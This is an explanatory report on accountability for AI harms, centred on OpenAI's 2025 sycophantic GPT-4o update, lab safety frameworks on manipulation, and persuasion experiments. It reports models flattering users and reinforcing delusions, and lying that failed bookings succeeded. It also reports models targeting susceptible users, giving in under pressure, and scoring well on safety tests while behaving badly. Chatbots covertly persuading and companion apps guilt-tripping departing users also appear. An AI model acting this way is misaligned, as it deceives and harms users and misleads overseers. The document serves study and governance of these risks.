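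The researchers counted 33 provisions that belong to particular layers. Of the 11 at the data and model layers, 10 shape decisions, while all 22 at later layers produce evidence. They conclude that a firm can meet every later requirement even if nobody has verified the choices it made at the start.

They also describe three handoffs between layers:

- **Data to model.** The data team passes on records of where the data came from, bias assessments, consent documents and summaries. No outside body checks that these are complete before the model team relies on them.
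- **Model to distribution.** The developer releases the model with technical documentation, model cards and, where the law requires it, a declaration of conformity. The researchers consider this the most consequential handoff, because legal roles take effect here and later firms cannot make up for missing documents.
- **Distribution to application.** The main accountability moves from the provider to the deployer, who usually cannot see how the developer made its early decisions.

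For the study companion, the first handoff happens inside A, the second is roughly from A to B, and the third is from B to C. All three run downstream. The researchers also draw a feedback loop from use back to training data, but it has no stage or handoff of its own. The maths teacher's observation would have to reach A through that loop.

#### How far the count holds

The totals are less exact than they look. They come from a table the researchers call a representative excerpt of their mapping, and the table yields 33 only if NIST's "Measure 1–2" counts as two provisions while "Arts. 16–17" and "Arts. 72–73" of the EU Act count as one each.

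Some of the labels are also debatable. Batzolis and colleagues' text calls the Act's duties for general-purpose models evidence-producing. Two of those duties, the training-data summary and adversarial testing, are in the early layers, where the count allows for only one evidence-producing provision. If both are counted as evidence-producing, the result is 9 of 11. Article 14 also counts as evidence-producing, even though it requires the provider to design a system that people can stop.

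The researchers acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive and that others might place some provisions at neighbouring stages. They expect the main pattern to survive, and a few changed labels would not overturn it. The definitions are a bigger problem. The researchers' examples of decisions (data, safety training, limits on capability) are all things a developer settles early, so the definitions themselves produce part of the pattern. B's decision to give the chatbot a warm personality comes late, as would a decision to remind pupils to come back every evening. These decisions may contribute more to dependence than anything A did.

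The researchers also based their stages on possible attacks. A pupil who uses the app as B intended is not attacking anything, so dividing the stages more finely on this basis would not reveal dependence.

The researchers' claim that enforcement is "absent" at the data and model layers is now too strong. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the Act's penalty rules initially excluded fines for providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine A for breaching its duties as a model developer.

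The claim still holds in a narrower form, since nobody outside A has to approve its data or safety training before it trains the model. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October, and pointed developers to the voluntary Code of Practice instead. If A's safety training made the model too agreeable, the Commission would struggle to show that A had broken a specific rule.

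#### The MIT count

Batzolis and colleagues read three frameworks closely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which found that governance documents mention risks most often at deployment and operation, instead had a language model classify more than 1,000 documents, most of them American, from a March 2026 snapshot. It calls the patterns indicative and has not finished validating the method. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers' pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

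The project scores how fully a document covers a subject. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the project's data, good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description, so a passing mention scores low.

The two studies used very different methods, so their agreement about the later stages is some evidence that they are right. The MIT study also found that a few risks, including security, privacy and lack of robustness, appear at all six stages, while risks to society tend to appear at only some.

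They recommend more attention to risk when developers collect and process data. That is good advice for biased training data, but it would do little for the pupils at school C, because nobody could find their dependence by inspecting A's data. Their dependence becomes visible when the product is in use, the stage that most of the rules already cover. Those rules would help more if they required someone to measure what happens to the pupils as well as how the system performs.

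### Where responsibility should lie

Commenters to NTIA took three main positions on which firms should be held responsible for harm, and there is a good argument for each.

#### The model developer

The Alignment Research Center told NTIA that evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities need to attack a system freely and fine-tune it, as well as test it under its intended conditions of use. SaferAI, another commenter, wanted AI laboratories to carry out risk assessments and admit outside auditors before release. Only the developer can arrange most of these tests, assessments and audits.

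Efficiency is an even better reason. If A's model flatters people, A can correct it once and improve every product built on it. Otherwise hundreds of small firms would each need to find a workaround, and many wouldn't do so. A also knows which answers its training rewarded, and it probably has more money and staff than B and C together. If A had to pay for the harm, A would have a reason to look for it.

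But A tests the model without the friendly personality or the pupils, and may not know that the user is twelve. If B downloaded the weights, A can't see the conversations or change B's copy.

#### Those who put the model to use

The Center for Data Innovation favoured overseeing operators because operators "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". This fits the study companion well, since B made the chatbot friendly and C put it in front of children. The same model in a tax helpline would probably not have made anyone dependent. B and C can also act the same day, without waiting for a new model. And if A had to answer for every use, it might forbid all products for children, including ones that help them.

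The term "operators" is a problem because it can mean B or C. B can study the conversations and redesign the app, but C can do little more than switch it off. If a school loses a useful homework tool every time something looks wrong, it will soon be reluctant to check for problems.

#### Defined shares for everyone

Other commenters wanted accountability to continue throughout a system's life. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting. NTIA agreed that everyone in the chain should share responsibility, but left how to divide it for "attention and elaboration elsewhere".

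One way to define the shares is with a responsibility matrix, a project-management tool that lists people against stages and records how involved each person is in each stage. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose one for AI, with six roles ranging from leaders to affected communities. They leave the cells blank because the right entries depend on the system. They tried their wider method on a document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance tool, interviewing 11 people who worked with the tools, and also asked six experts for their views. They describe the evidence as exploratory.

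Their roles describe people around one system, but the people around the study companion work in three organisations. A matrix for dependence could therefore use those organisations, A, B and C, as its columns.

| Stage and task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: treat dependence as a risk | Discloses the model's known tendencies | **Leads** | Describes its pupils and planned use |
| Test: run a trial lasting several weeks | Gives notice of model changes | **Leads** | Hosts the trial |
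| Operate: measure pupils' habits every term | Receives summaries | **Leads**, using its logs | Reports what teachers notice |
| Act on the app: change instructions, limit sessions or withdraw it | Advises | **Leads** | Can suspend use at its own school |
| Act on the model: investigate and retrain | **Leads**, by an agreed date | Supplies evidence | Receives the result |

B leads on four tasks because it holds the conversations, can compare schools and controls the chatbot's instructions. A leads only on tasks that require changing the weights. A gets summaries because it can investigate a pattern without reading children's chats. For this product, the third position seems the best of the three, as long as each task has a single lead who can do it.

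Kim and colleagues wrote some interview questions that would test whether the arrangement exists in practice. They ask leaders who is monitoring the system and what would make them shut it down, and they ask the people who test and integrate a system how they know when to roll a model back. They have much less to ask the pupils. The main question for end users is how they use the model's output to make a decision, which would not reveal that a pupil had stopped making decisions.

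A serious objection to letting B lead is that B may profit from the habit it is supposed to measure, since schools may renew their subscriptions because pupils use the app a lot. C should therefore see the results, and an outsider should be able to check them. Kim and colleagues designed their method for outside assessors, and one of their four overall grades is for inadequate access. B would receive that grade if it refused to open its logs.

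The last row of the matrix is the hardest to secure. EU law will require a written agreement between A and B only if the app grades pupils. If the app only chats, B would have to negotiate a retraining deadline without that legal requirement.

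## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. This happened even though OpenAI made both the model and the product, so it held the conversations and could change the weights. With the study companion, the firm that notices a problem has to persuade another firm to retrain the model.

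OpenAI published two post-mortems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days of the release, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more technical detail. That November, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

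### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend its staff watched usage and feedback while users complained online. One user had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT had replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to curb the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

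The rollback was quick, but the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI restored it anyway because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

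OpenAI had also received a warning in March, when Altman and other executives got emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

### What the pre-release checks measured

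OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes separately, then combine the good ones into a single update. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they made the model sycophantic, which makes this a case of emergent behaviour within one training process.

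The combined model then went through several checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
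| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of real users | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but it had not yet made their work part of the release process. Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the winning version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back each day. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings as part of the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well, whatever else it had learned, and testing it on more users would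 not have fixed this.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers described the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

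OpenAI's managers released the update because its metrics were good, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI has since described the decision as "the wrong call".

### How approval turns into flattery

The update was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that a scoring system rates highly. This training led to flattery in five steps.

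1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each answer, for example for accuracy, safety and how much users like it.
3. The training procedure combines the scores, giving each signal a weight.
4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
5. After many rounds, the model has picked up whatever reliably raises the score, including habits nobody meant to reward.

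Adding a reward signal changes the influence of the others. OpenAI thinks the April changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model produces a candid answer and a flattering one.

| Answer | Quality score | User approval | Total at 90% quality, 10% approval | Total at 60% quality, 40% approval |
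|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The answers and their ratings are the same in both cases, but the change in weights is enough to make training favour flattery.

The effect is hard to see in a single reply. "That's a thoughtful plan" is ordinary politeness, and a tester who reads it once has no reason to object. The same praise matters more when someone hears it every day about a plan to stop taking medication. People also rate replies before they find out whether the advice was good. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

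### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown where this kind of training could lead. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations, marked the best and worst by user rating, and retrained the model on them.

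The study used four settings: therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. The original model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging simulated users to take drugs if they seemed to want encouragement. It also told users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

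At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by limiting such users to a small minority, only 2% in one version, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use these hints, encouraging harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could exploit other differences between the groups.

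Williams and colleagues tried two remedies.

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the model scored better on safety benchmarks, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful. This helped more, though not everywhere. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

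Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the damage. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. A company that relied on average scores could therefore release such a model in good faith.

The experiment was limited because it used simulated users and small models, and it rewarded user approval almost exclusively, whereas OpenAI added approval to several other signals. The researchers also acknowledge that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. OpenAI has not reported that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people, and the April update flattered users so widely that they noticed within hours. A model that flattered only 2% of users might have stayed in service much longer.

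Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's own estimate, made after GPT-5 came out, that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people on the same basis, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't establish that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but with this many users, an average can hide problems that affect hundreds of thousands of people.

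Later work has not found a reliable way to prevent sycophancy through training. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophantic models. An April 2026 *Nature* paper, listed in the references of *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Product builders often want a warm chatbot, so they will face this trade-off again.

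### Why long conversations are harder

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

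*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 20-turn conversations where another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and increased. The two models made referrals about equally often overall, so a single score for the whole conversation would not have shown the difference.

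Models also become more likely to give in as a user keeps pressing them. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. On questions with a false assumption, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25% within five turns and on 65% within 25. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 51% and 97%. These figures include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start. The researchers could read the reasoning of some models, and in 50% to 89% of the failures examined, it still contained the correct position even though the model had given in to the user.

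OpenAI has since added a safeguard that works across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the number of remaining failures is unclear. The summaries also cover only acute dangers, so a user who is slowly coming to depend on ChatGPT would not trigger one.

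### Who could have caught it

The flattery reached users mainly because nobody was responsible for testing for it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. But no update had to pass a sycophancy test before release, so the rule had no effect at the stage where it was needed. Clearer contracts or better handoff documents would not have helped, because there was no handoff between firms.

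The testers who felt uneasy had seen the behaviour but had no power to stop the release, and the managers who had that power gave more weight to the A/B test. A sycophancy test alone would not have fixed this if managers could overrule it whenever users seemed happy.

Timing was a smaller part of the problem, since the behaviour existed before release and some staff had encountered it. However, no short test could have measured the effect on people over weeks or months. OpenAI had some evidence on such effects from its work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which they surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may partly be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more, but it was a good reason to be wary of an update that was so successful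 at bringing people back every day.

### What OpenAI changed

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process.

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the pre-release checks.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
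- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The first of these is the most important because it gives the testers' judgement some force. It is also the hardest to check from outside, since the public may never learn of a release that OpenAI blocks for this reason.

By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) was sorting its safeguards into four stages: model design and pre-training, post-training and alignment, pre-deployment evaluations, and post-deployment monitoring. Its newer methods link the last two stages. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, which takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Staff look for unwanted behaviour in the new replies, estimate how common it will be and check the estimate after release. The method would probably have caught the April flattery, because it uses real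 requests and doesn't depend on whether people like the answer. But the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so the method can't show how a conversation with the new model would develop over 50 messages.

A month later OpenAI said that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, and that companies should combine tests with limited, monitored releases that they can reverse. OpenAI had reversed the update quickly in April 2025, but only after everyone had received it.

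Commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### Whether current models flatter less

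OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues tested models in the ChatGPT interface and found about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions. GPT-5 was still sycophantic, however, and rarely challenged the user. The audit used only 14 opening prompts, and its results changed when the researchers used the API, which other firms use to build products on the models. One model tested through the API reversed its behaviour within two months, so a firm could test a model and soon be selling a product that behaves differently.

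Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic turned common forms of pushback into training exercises, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as the previous model on relationship questions in a difficult test. Claude did the grading, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new exercises. Even so, Anthropic used what it learned from conversations to change training, a feedback loop that the study companion lacks. Anthropic could do this because it had both the conversations and the model's weights.

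AI models across the industry show little sign of becoming less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Progress can also reverse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 2.0 models an average sycophancy score of 1.43, the 2.5 models 1.83 and the 3.0 models 1.48, which is not statistically different from the 2.0 score.

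Conlon and Schwardmann also report more encouraging results. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and let some of them consult a chatbot first. The chatbot favoured each person's initial view, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they used it than if they didn't. Its useful information seems to have outweighed its bias. A more flattering version did not have this benefit, and people liked it slightly less. This suggests more flattery does not always win more users, despite what OpenAI saw in its A/B test. But these were short chats about set tasks, and most of the people who worried OpenAI had been talking to ChatGPT about their own lives, often for hours a day.

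The study of 102 models looked only at first replies, where sycophancy is hardest to find. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models in conversations with five replies each, and 94% of the failures they cite came after the first reply. Grok 4.6 behaved sycophantically in the fewest scenarios (26%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the most (64%). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 27%.

A system prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 3% and Gemini's to 7%, but it also made most of the models colder. In separate scenarios testing responses to people's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. But product builders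 normally write the system prompt, so a firm that buys access to a model can reduce flattery without waiting for the developer to retrain it.

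## Where AI laboratories place manipulation

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tests for before release. Nine days later, it began releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own list. Although the two companies make similar chatbots, Google DeepMind measures the danger in the model, while OpenAI mostly writes rules against it and monitors for it after release.

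Both lists are part of safety frameworks. In these documents, an AI laboratory names the capabilities that could cause severe harm and sets the level at which each one requires added safeguards. The frameworks are company policies that the laboratory can rewrite, although California law and the EU's Code of Practice now call for such documents.

### OpenAI takes persuasion out of its tests

The first version of OpenAI's framework had four tracked categories, which OpenAI listed as cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A capability now has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

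- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can track how close a model is to enabling that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could do it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

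OpenAI states that persuasion does not meet its criteria, but not which ones it fails. Measurement is unlikely to be the obstacle, since researchers often run persuasion experiments. Persuasion more likely fails on severity and speed, because a distorted election is hard to express in deaths or dollars and a campaign of lies does its damage slowly. The criteria suit sudden disasters, as do the EU's deadlines for incident reports.

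OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its examples are an industry standard for recording where images and video came from, and state laws on the same subject. These may help against faked video, but they don't help someone talking to what they already know is a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists the replacements for the tests: the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The Model Spec guides training, the restrictions bind customers, and the investigations generally begin after someone has misused the product. None of them is a test that a model must pass before release. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in an October version since updated, says that the company's production models "do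 not yet fully reflect" the document.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or covering it under the company's existing rules on development and use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category". OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, so persuasion would have been an obvious candidate.

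Manipulation returned to an OpenAI list in May 2026, when the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets California's law and the EU Code. The Code makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess. The framework defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as the main examples. For the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability. For manipulation it has no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release is often better than testing before it.

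This argument has some merit. An influence operation consists of many accounts, a posting schedule and an audience, none of which exists when testers examine a new model, and a single fake comment looks much like a sincere one. But OpenAI also monitors for hackers after release and still tests its models' hacking ability beforehand, so the need for monitoring is not a reason to skip testing.

OpenAI may soon replace its April 2025 framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra neared the "critical" level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. The rewrite began because of hacking, so it may well leave the placement of persuasion unchanged.

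### Google DeepMind adds a level

In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, describes a critical capability level as the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds further protection. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

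The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) keeps manipulation in its chapter on misuse, next to weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that AI is becoming part of everyday life, so the company needs to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate people harmfully. The company still describes the manipulation level as exploratory.

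Anthropic has taken a third course, dealing with manipulation mainly in training, through a published constitution that tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and argument. It also studies real conversations, and has measured how often Claude flatters people who ask for personal advice. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it thought the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, consists largely of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and rules for risk reports. It has no section devoted to manipulation, though its section headings don't single out any other danger either.

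One laboratory places manipulation under capability testing, another under customer rules and monitoring, and a third under training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define it chiefly as something a bad actor uses a model to do. Neither definition fits well when a company's own product manipulates its customers.

### What a model can do when told to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

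| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of competition | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
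| AI models | An instruction to persuade with information | About 14 |

The researchers made 318 separate estimates for individual people in the first two experiments, and none of them exceeded the AI average.

The AI models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader told them something false.

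A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised 21p more per person than the control group, and the canvassers raised 7p more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers, debaters and other humans no longer had a detectable effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second decision about donating.

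This method doesn't require a finished product or a public release, so a laboratory could run it on an unreleased model and compare the result with the previous model's. It can also detect differences between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Both points support Google DeepMind's view that a laboratory can measure the capability in advance, and weaken Anthropic's 2024 reason for leaving it out, though that reason was fair at the time.

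Google DeepMind measures both efficacy, meaning whether the model changes minds, and propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques. In the laboratory's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues steered the model towards manipulation explicitly in some conversations and less explicitly in others. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a laboratory needs to measure both.

Even with both, these tests show what a model does when a researcher gives it a goal. In a product, whoever writes the instructions sets the goal. Some of the persuasive power also comes from the product. If AI is so convincing because its replies are long and fast, a builder that caps their length has probably made its chatbot less persuasive without changing the model.

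### Eight weeks of covert argument

Until recently, there was little evidence on how much this ability affects people in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

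One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one final conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert version would shift support by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

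The chatbot's main difficulty was finding openings to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the subject because it is connected to jobs, money and AI, which people talk about, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested money topics on the home page. By the end, basic income had come up at least once for 60% of the group, but the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

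Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. Among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it few, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Both models used on the service were capable of persuasion, since they changed people's minds about basic income in a separate experiment when told to argue openly.

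People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study.

This is fairly reassuring about the size of the risk in one respect. A company that secretly gave its chatbot a political instruction would probably not swing many voters on a single issue, and the harder it tried, the more likely it would be to get caught. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues. Experiments like Hackenburg's measure the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who sit through it, and people rarely have one with a chatbot by accident.

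I would not stretch the result much further than that.

The instruction was deliberately restrained and came only through the system prompt, and participants knew they were in a study. A developer could also train a model to persuade, which earlier research suggests works better. A one-point shift, if real, could still decide a close election.

A test of the model before release would miss such an attempt, because the hidden instruction comes later. But covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues recommend that outsiders regularly ask public chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. A builder could check even earlier by replaying old conversations with the hidden instruction switched on. The researchers did this with participants' conversations to predict how often the chatbot would raise the subject, and the predictions correctly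 identified the people who later heard more of it.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Political persuasion is possible only when a relevant subject comes up, but an app designed to keep its users can try to stop them from leaving at the end of every conversation.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes from six popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Roughly four in ten replies used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some ignored the goodbye or role-played holding the person back. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, did none of this, so a companion built on a language model does not have to behave this way.

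The researchers then tried the same tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as neutral ones. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app for good, so they may hurt the business in the long run. A firm that judges its chatbot by session length could easily miss this.

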